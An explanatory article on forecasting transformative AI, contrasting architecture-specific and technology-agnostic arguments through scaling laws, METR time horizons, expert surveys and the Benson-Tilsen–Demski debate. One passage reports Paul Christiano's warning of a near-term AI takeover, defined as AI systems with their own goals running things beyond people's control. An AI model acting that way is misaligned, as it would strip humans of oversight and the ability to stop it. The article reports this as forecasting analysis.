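# Architecture-specific and technology-agnostic arguments in forecasts of transformative AI

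## What is being forecast, and why the kind of argument matters

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the next century, and they rest on two broad kinds of argument. An architecture-specific argument has a premise that holds only for a particular way of building AI, for example that language models will keep improving as developers use more computation. A technology-agnostic argument has premises that would hold whichever way of building AI succeeded, for example that ambitious research goals usually take a long time. Many forecasts mix the two. The difference matters because the two kinds go wrong in different circumstances. If progress with today's methods stalls, every forecast that extrapolates from those methods fails at once, while a forecast based on general base rates barely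 changes. If today's methods turn out to be enough, the base-rate forecast will have put the arrival of transformative AI much too late.

### Transformative AI and AGI

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition specifies the AI's effects but not its abilities. Other forecasters prefer a target defined by ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

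AGI and transformative AI may not arrive together. AI that automated only scientific research might transform the world without being general, and AGI might exist inside one company for a while before much changed outside it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND think tank, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. The gaps can be long. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories took decades to become much more productive after electricity arrived. The lag for AI is probably shorter because software spreads faster than electric motors, but anyone using an AGI date to forecast transformative AI still has to estimate that lag.

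The phrase "as well as a human" also leaves open which human is meant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the bar at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Other definitions set a lower bar or include physical work.

Such choices can move a forecast date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in autumn 2023. Among the 1,714 who estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Among the 774 who estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, it gave a 50% chance by 2116.

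An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so these two dates should be close together. They are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), which may have made them think of obstacles. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions for both questions were to consider only feasibility. "AI researchers expect it around mid-century" and "AI researchers expect it next century" are both fair reports of the same survey, but either one alone mostly reflects the question's wording.

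### A forecast is a spread of probability over years

The years 2047 and 2116 are medians, not predictions that something will happen in those years. A median here is the year in which the estimated probability of arrival reaches 50%. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves to get a probability of arrival by any given year. The tails are the small probabilities of a much earlier or much later arrival.

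The forecast about tasks put the probability at 10% by 2027, so "about twenty years away" and "a one in ten chance by next year" describe the same forecast. For many decisions, the chance of early arrival matters more than the median date. For example, a safeguard that takes five years to build is worth starting now if there is an appreciable chance of needing it in five years.

The most likely single year often comes before the median, because the late tail is long. A forecaster might put 12% on 2027, more than on any other year, and spread the rest so thinly over the following decades that the median falls in 2032. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team saw 2027 as close to the most likely year, while one member's median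 had already moved later by publication. Many readers nevertheless took the year in the title to be a median forecast.

These spreads are also less reliable than they look on a chart, because the answers depended on the format of the question. Half of the respondents to the 2023 survey gave a probability for fixed years, and half gave a year for fixed probabilities. On the question about tasks, the median was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second.

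### The ways of building AI, and how their progress gets measured

In this field, a paradigm is a broad way of building AI. For the first few decades, researchers mostly wrote the rules for AI systems themselves. Expert systems, which companies bought in large numbers in the 1980s, contained hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers got from specialists such as doctors. The rise and decline of these systems make a good test of forecasting arguments.

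Deep learning replaces hand-written rules with training. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure called gradient descent runs examples through the network and nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Deep learning took over much of the field after 2012, when a deep network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that handles long text well. Large language models are mostly transformers that learn by predicting the next fragment of text across a large part of what people have written. Reasoning models are language models trained further, by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer can check. They work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI brought them to the public in 2024.

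Reasoning models are a kind of language model, and language models are a kind of deep learning, so "the current paradigm" can have a narrow or a broad meaning. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human level "under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted)", and their safety plan covers large general models that learn by gradient descent. Their assumption would still hold if a better network replaced the transformer, but not if developers went back to hand-written rules.

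Forecasts about deep learning rely heavily on a few quantities. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a transformer, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

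Algorithmic progress means that developers need fewer operations to get the same result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as many operations as before, and better algorithms make each one three times as effective, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

A scaling law is a measured formula that links a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this form:

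$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from several hundred training runs. They put $\alpha$ at about 0.34, so a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the middle term by a little more than half. Each further tenfold increase cuts it by the same proportion, so steady improvement requires exponentially growing inputs.

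A scaling law yields a prediction error, but a forecaster can't work out from the formula alone what error corresponds to doing a scientist's job, and has to supply that link separately. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a model that made the link with the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They used it to set the effective compute at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. They call the method's weaknesses "huge" because it is unclear which time horizon matches that point, or whether any finite one does.

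### Two arguments that disagree by decades

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extended the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line, which reaches a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world with no AI. The argument is architecture-specific because it requires the kind of system now in use to keep improving at its recent pace until it reaches the milestone. If a different kind of system is needed, the recent pace is irrelevant.

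The technology-agnostic argument assumes nothing about neural networks or anything else inside the machine. Researchers have aimed at machines with general human intelligence since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and seventy years later they do not have AGI as defined above. If nothing marks 2026 as especially early or late in the search, there is an even chance that at least half of the total wait still lies ahead, which puts the median another seventy years off, in 2096. The chance of success within the next $s$ years is $s/(70+s)$, or about 4% for three years. This is a version of Lindy's law, the rule that the expected further wait for something grows in proportion to the time already elapsed.

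The seventy-year argument gives about a 1.4% chance that AGI will arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year. That would not yet be AGI, but they also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, so the choice of milestone explains little of the gap between the forecasts.

The seventy-year argument is the weaker of the two as it stands, because it would give the same answer if nobody had made any progress since 1956. But extrapolating the trend in a straight line is still risky. If present methods cannot produce a particular skill, the trend may not bend until further progress requires that skill.

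### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Paul Christiano's forecasts are near the early end of current opinion. He helped invent the standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own run things and people can no longer stop them. This is narrower than the arrival of transformative AI because it requires a loss of control as well as great capability. In an interview a week later, he put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the risk of takeover in that year at nearer 10% than 1%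 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, has changed his own forecast considerably since earlier in 2026, when he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In late November he brought together two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50% that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The gap comes mostly from disagreement over whether AI that does AI research, with a fixed stock of computer chips, would set off a long run of self-reinforcing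 progress, and not from differing definitions.

The medians around mid-century come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on other forecasting questions) estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, *if it happens*, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

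Once the "if" is factored in, the typical expert gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, with an overall median somewhere in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, months before the evidence that moved Patel and the AI Futures Project. What moved the AI Futures Project most was a November finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated the pace of progress over the preceding 18 months. Differences in dates and definitions therefore explain some of the distance between Christiano and the panel, but probably not most of it.

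### The inside view and the outside view

The distinction between architecture-specific and technology-agnostic arguments looks much like an older one in the study of forecasting, between the inside view and the outside view. The inside view builds a forecast from the details of the case, while the outside view starts from how similar cases (the reference class) turned out. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), illustrate the difference with Kahneman's own team, which was designing a school curriculum. Taking the inside view, the members looked at their plans and progress and guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then took the outside view and recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight more years.

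Architecture-specific and technology-agnostic arguments differ in what has to be true of the machine for them to hold. The older distinction between inside and outside views concerns how a forecaster reasons. The two distinctions often line up, with architecture-specific arguments taking the inside view and technology-agnostic ones the outside view. The seventy-year argument, for example, is a pure outside view.

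The straight-line extrapolation to 2027 is architecture-specific, yet it comes close to an outside view. It relies on the trend continuing as it has so far, with no account of how an AI would come to do research well. The same forecasters take the inside view in a larger model of how automated research would speed up further research. By contrast, Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI which automates research would lead to more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which would automate still more research. They take the inside view, tracing a mechanism step by step, but the mechanism would work for any AI able to do research, however it was built.

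The lesson of the curriculum team is that planners should trust the record of similar projects over their own plans. This is a reason for a forecaster to find a reference class, not a reason to prefer technology-agnostic arguments. Trends in deep learning since 2012 and ambitious research goals since 1900 are both candidate reference classes, and they give very different dates.

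## How to tell which kind of argument you have

Most arguments about timing leave out some of their premises. For example, a forecaster who extrapolates a curve rarely states the assumption that AGI will be the same kind of system as those on the curve. Whether the argument is architecture-specific can depend on that missing premise, so the first step is to write the argument out in full. The second is to suppose that researchers build AGI with some other method and check which premises still hold.

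### The substitution procedure

1. Write the conclusion as a date or a spread of probability over dates, and list every premise it needs, including the ones that usually go without saying.
2. Wherever a premise mentions or assumes language models, put another method in their place. Do this once with expert systems and once with a learning method that nobody has invented yet.
3. Mark each premise that would still be true and would still support the conclusion.
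4. Vary each premise over the range that a reasonable person might accept, and find the one that fixes the date.

An argument can fail for one substitute and hold for the other. "More computation brings better AI" fails for expert systems, which depended more on engineers writing good rules than on fast machines, but it may well hold for a new learning method. Step 3 covers support as well as truth because a fact can remain true but no longer support the forecast. For example, past growth in training compute would not help predict the date of AGI if AGI came from a method that needed little training.

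Sarma and colleagues report that METR measured a time horizon of nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster who thinks AI could take over most research engineering once the horizon reaches a working month, or 160 hours, would then predict late 2028, because 160 hours is about 32 times as long and five doublings take 35 months. This argument has four premises: horizons have doubled at this pace, they will continue to, a working month is long enough, and developers will keep getting money and chips.

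If we replace language models with expert systems, the last two premises still hold. The two about pace don't, because METR measured the pace for language models. This pace also determines the forecast date. Halving the doubling time brings the date forward by almost a year and a half. Requiring a horizon four times as long delays it by 14 months, the time two more doublings take at the measured pace. The argument is therefore architecture-specific.

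Almost every argument has some premise that doesn't depend on the architecture, even if it is only that no war stops the research. Calling all of these arguments "mixed" would make the label useless, so it is better to keep it for arguments in which both architecture-specific and technology-agnostic premises can change the forecast date a lot.

### Common arguments, sorted

| Argument | Premise that fixes the date | With another method in place of language models | Kind |
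|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law extrapolation | Error keeps falling with compute at the measured rate until it is low enough | Fails: the formula describes one family of networks | Architecture-specific |
| Task time horizons | Horizons keep doubling at the recent pace | Fails: the pace is that of language models | Architecture-specific |
| Exhaustion of training data | Models need more human text than exists | Fails for methods that do not learn from human text | Architecture-specific |
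| Poor data efficiency | Models need far more examples than people do | Fails: another method might learn faster | Architecture-specific |
| Lack of originality | Models only recombine what people have written | Fails: another method might not | Architecture-specific |
| Falling price of computation | Cheaper computation soon makes a sufficient amount affordable | The price still falls, but this helps only methods that can use more computation | Mixed |
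| The bitter lesson | Methods that exploit cheap computation win in the end | Holds for search and learning, fails for hand-written rules | Mixed, with no date of its own |
| Brain comparisons | AGI takes about as much computation as a brain, or as a brain's learning | The facts about brains hold, but the conversion to training compute may not | Mixed |
| Record of past technologies | Ambitious goals succeed at some typical rate | Holds | Technology-agnostic |
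| Long-run economic growth | Growth shifts to a faster mode after some typical interval | Holds, if AI causes the next shift | Technology-agnostic |
| Past AI winters | Booms in AI tend to end in years of slow progress | Holds | Technology-agnostic |
| Slow spread of earlier technologies | Large economic effects come decades after an invention | Holds | Technology-agnostic |
| Expert surveys | Researchers know something about the date | Depends on what the researchers are going by | Inherited from the respondents |
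| Market interest rates | Investors would push rates up if they expected transformative AI soon | Depends on what the investors are going by | Inherited from the investors |

Sceptical arguments appear in both groups. A proof that language models are inadequate does not show that AGI is far off, though people often treat it as if it did. Showing that language models cannot be original, for instance, does not establish when a more original method will arrive. An argument for a late date also needs the premise that the replacement will take a long time, and that premise is usually technology-agnostic. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who holds that language models cannot reach human level because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Yet in 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much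 longer.

Architecture-specific objections also go out of date. Each new generation of models can change the facts about data efficiency or originality, but not the history of AI winters. Some objections are specific to one kind of language model. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will use up the stock of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. That shortage is serious for models that learn only by predicting text, but less so for reasoning models, which also learn from problems with checkable answers.

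The argument from slow spread concerns the lag between AGI and transformative AI, not the date of AGI. A forecaster who uses the growth argument to estimate when the economy will next speed up must still estimate the chance that AI will be the cause before getting a date for AI, as Epoch AI points out in its review of timeline models. The interest-rate argument also involves no claims about machines. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead, so interest rates should rise if many investors expect either. But those investors may well have based their expectations on the same curves as everyone else.

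### The bitter lesson

The bitter lesson is the hardest row to sort, since people on both sides of the debate about language models invoke it. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to work as if they had a fixed amount of computation, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best way to improve. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

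Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning through self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says search and learning are the two techniques that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

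The bitter lesson doesn't hold if you substitute expert systems, because it implies that hand-written knowledge will lose. It still holds if you substitute any new method based on search or learning, including one that makes language models obsolete. Sutton thinks this may happen. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. If systems that learn from their own experience overtake them, he said, "it will be another instance of the bitter lesson". So the many people who cite his essay as a reason to scale up language models are adding a premise that he doubts.

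"The Bitter Lesson" also does not give a date for AGI. It predicts which kind of method will win but not how much computation AGI needs, so a forecaster has to get that figure elsewhere, for example from estimates of the brain's computation. The essay is weaker evidence than its confident tone implies, because Sutton gives four cases that came out the same way and does not describe how he chose them or look for any that went the other way.

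### A hard case: Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI far better than people at almost everything is likely by about 2030. Demski started with a probability of 50–60%. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the work of companies like OpenAI would lead to AGI by 2030.

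One of Demski's early arguments extrapolated from progress within a single method. He said that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from data that humans produced. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had written it.

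Benson-Tilsen's main question was more general. AI systems had learned to do more and more tasks, but he thought they still did badly on truly novel ones. To infer a short timeline from this, a forecaster has to assume that the same research programmes will soon produce systems that do well on novel tasks too. Benson-Tilsen asked what "justifies this induction".

Demski's answer relied more on the laboratories' record than on the models'. Developers had changed their training methods twice in about four years, adding people's ratings with ChatGPT in 2022 and automatically checked problems with reasoning models in 2024. Each change raised the limit on how capable a model could become. A model that only imitates text can become about as capable as the people who wrote it. Training on ratings can improve it as far as people can recognise a good answer, and automatic checking can improve it as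 far as a computer can test, which may be well beyond human level. Demski asked what developers might change in the next four years.

Demski's argument is an induction over methods, on the premise that each one will stop yielding progress and developers will quickly find another. Under the substitution procedure, this premise survives if the next training method replaces the one behind reasoning models, but it becomes doubtful if the replacement is quite unlike a language model. The two past changes behind the argument both kept the language model and added a stage of training, so they are fair evidence of how fast developers can improve language models but poor evidence of how fast they could find a substitute. The argument is therefore technology-agnostic across training methods but architecture-specific to deep learning, and a forecaster who uses it has to state how wide a substitution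 it is meant to survive.

The date depends mainly on how many more changes are necessary. At one change every two years, one or two would take two to four years, and six would take twelve. That pace comes from only two cases in the laboratories' record, which does not show how many changes remain. Benson-Tilsen made much the same point in his closing remarks. A bridge is more likely to exist soon if people are trying to build one, but nobody can predict when they will finish without knowing what they still have to work out.

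Demski wrote that if nothing changed by July 2030 except the size of training runs, which he expected to grow 568-fold, he would give superintelligence by then no more than a 10% chance. By the end of the debate, he put the chance at about 30%, because he thought either scaling alone or one or two major changes in training would have to be enough to produce AI capable of major innovation. Most of that 30% therefore seems to come from the changes in training, and from AI speeding up the research that leads to them.

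Benson-Tilsen compared Demski's reasoning to watching the number of horses per carriage double from one to eight and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people had invented several more technologies. The analogy is a good objection to extrapolating within one method, but a much weaker objection to an induction over methods, because Benson-Tilsen grants that new methods keep appearing. Demski accepted most of the analogy.

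Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this kind of technology-agnostic optimism to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the technical route to superhuman intelligence could not yet be predicted and was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology levels off but that progress across successive technologies is exponential. Kurzweil and Benson-Tilsen thus agree that every method levels off, but disagree about how long the next one takes to arrive.

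Benson-Tilsen's own case also combines both kinds of argument. He starts from a technology-agnostic claim that general intelligence probably needs several deep ideas, which machines do not come to embody by chance. His late dates depend on current systems showing little sign of having those ideas, and his evidence for that is architecture-specific. He argues that language models need far more data than people do, and that they take concepts from human writing, whereas a child works out what a chair is largely on its own and learns the word afterwards.

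Demski disputed both points. On data, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers matched GPT-2 with transformers trained on about as much language as a person learns from. Benson-Tilsen answered that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. On originality, Demski cited an experiment in which a model that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write its code. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed a model attaching a label to something it already had. Both exchanges concern the models of mid-2025, and better models could prove Demski right without affecting the premise about deep ideas.

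### Common sorting errors

The two men also disagreed about what to compare AGI with. Benson-Tilsen thought the missing ideas were the kind that most thinkers never have and a lucky one has once. Demski asked what reference class this came from. In his experience, someone who tries to speed up an algorithm can often make it ten times faster just by putting in the work. He also asked why Benson-Tilsen excluded the recent progress of AI itself. Each comparison favours the conclusion its proponent already held. There is no list of past inventions of general intelligence to settle the matter, so a forecaster can nearly always find a reference class that gives the desired answer.

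A partial remedy is to write down what belongs in the reference class before working out the date, then try a class that points the other way and report both results. Comparing them can also show which parts of the forecast depend on the choice of class. Epoch AI's review covers three models that start from different base rates: the failure of AI research so far, the rate of important discoveries in AI, and past shifts in economic growth. Their probabilities of transformative AI by 2050 are 11%, 8% and 8%, but their medians are much further apart, with one after the year 3000 and the others after 2100. The choice of base rate barely affects the probability by 2050, and the medians deserve little trust. However, three models is a small sample, and none uses the recent trend in deep learning as its reference class.

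Another error is to call any trend line an outside view and treat it as technology-agnostic. Daniel Kokotajlo criticized this habit in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). His list of things he had heard people call the outside view included reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to surveys or markets, intuitive corrections for bias, and the feeling that something sounds too much like science fiction. His list for the inside view also included trend extrapolation, if it came with a reason for choosing that trend. Ajeya Cotra's model, which compares AI training with the computation in brains, was on both lists. Kokotajlo objected that reference classes have a good reputation in forecasting research, and that people extend this reputation to the other methods because they share the name. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

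Some readers thought this went too far. One reviewer found the distinction useful and thought misuse was a reason to ask people what they mean rather than to ban the word. Another kept using the terms to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. That seems reasonable, but it does not help separate architecture-specific arguments from technology-agnostic ones, because a pattern can belong to one method or to many. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of accelerating progress. Fisher and Severini recount that he later predicted progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams's trend and METR's trend in time horizons are both patterns, but only METR's depends on a particular way of building machines that think, so classifying a trend requires looking at what it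 measures.

The most serious error is probably counting a survey as independent evidence when its respondents were looking at the same scaling curves as everyone else. Suppose a scaling model, a survey and a prediction market each provide three-to-one evidence for early AGI. If they are independent, a forecaster who starts at even odds should end at 27 to one, or about 96%. If the survey and the market only reflect the scaling model, the forecaster should end at three to one, or 75%.

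Sarma and colleagues come close to this mistake. They describe surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent approaches, and so take their shared shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. But they also report that prediction markets often move quickly after major model releases. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for a fairly undemanding version of AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues are more careful about investment, noting that the companies spending the most on AI often predict the earliest dates.

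Epoch AI thinks most forecasts based on judgement probably draw on recent progress in machine learning. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, seems to have brought its AGI dates forward largely because it began to rely less on base rates and more on models of current progress. Surveys and markets still contain some independent information, since researchers know about unpublished work and may notice obstacles that don't appear in trend curves. To judge how much independent information they contain, a forecaster can ask respondents for their reasons or check whether their dates jump whenever a new model comes out.

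## Getting a date from the methods now in use

Forecasters take three steps to get a date from the trend curves that influence many surveys and markets. They choose a measure of AI that has improved regularly, decide what level of it would count as transformative, and extend the trend to that level. The second step is the weakest because nobody has seen transformative AI, so nobody knows what it would score.

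### Why a scaling law gives no date by itself

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a predicted error of about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes a hundred times as much training compute and lowers the predicted error to about 1.81. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, that hundredfold increase takes about three years.

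That date is for reaching an error of 1.81, not any particular ability. Most of the error (1.69) would remain in a model of any size, so more training compute can reduce only the last quarter of a point above that. Forecasters have to link error to useful ability separately, using tests of what models could do at each level of error or effective compute. Some instead set the required level by comparison with the human brain.

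The relationship between error and ability can also change. Reasoning models got much better at mathematics and programming through a later stage of training that the formula doesn't cover.

### What drives training compute, and what could stop it

Training compute is still useful to a forecaster because its causes are easier to project than AI abilities are. It equals spending multiplied by operations per dollar. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI also found that operations per dollar on AI chips grow by about 30% a year. Together these give growth of about threefold a year, less than the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. A move to lower-precision arithmetic probably explains some of the difference, since the 30% figure compares chips at the same precision.

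Training runs have also become longer, by roughly a fifth a year since 2010. Forecasters shouldn't count this separately from spending, because longer runs cost more and the spending figure already includes them. Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that no run is worth continuing for much more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. A 100-day run can therefore grow by less than a factor of five.

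Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given error about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows nearly threefold a year. Combined with the growth in training compute, this means effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. These estimates mostly predate reasoning models, so they are a poor guide to how efficient the newer stage of training has become.

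In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, ten thousand times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electric power was the tightest constraint. Chip supply would allow a run four or five times larger, and data supply one about ten times larger, though the uncertainty in each estimate is at least as big as the gaps between them. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations also needs hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which companies will make only if earlier models have earned enough or investors expect later ones to.

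Spending can't grow 2.4-fold a year for long before it takes up a large share of the economy. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would take more than twice as long to double. The slowdown would probably be worse, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A forecaster who relies on these trends should therefore give the years up to about 2030 a higher annual chance of success than later years.

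### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known link from compute to ability is METR's time horizon. For the version described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff assembled over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. They paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the remaining tasks they used estimates or times from quality checks. Each AI gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

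$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. $H$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which $p$ is one half. If $b$ is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as $H$.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI can work alone, but AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the horizon doesn't imply an even chance on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person used for comparison is new to the project,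 such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knew the code would be quicker.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. Soon afterwards, the leading models became too good for the test to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the test had too few long tasks that the model failed. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

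In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

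Reanalyses mostly support the trend but give less reason to trust any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could also make the doubling time wrong.

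Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that equal multiples of the time a task takes humans were not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models moved through that easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which probably made the trend since 2023 look faster than it was. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose at a nearly steady rate, and today's models are well past that point.

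*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, gives another reason to expect a slower pace. When trial-and-error training took up a tiny share of a developer's computation, the developer could multiply it many times over while adding little to the total. Once that share is sizable, this kind of training can grow only as fast as the total. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November does not yet show this slowdown.

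### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant pace, the wait for a given target is:

$$\text{wait} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

If the present horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, then a working month of 167 hours is 4.2 times as long, which is about 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take a little over seven months. The table measures time from METR's November update and compares the recent pace with the pace since 2019.

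| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months: mid-2027 | 13 months: around the start of 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months: mid-2028 | 37 months: end of 2029 |
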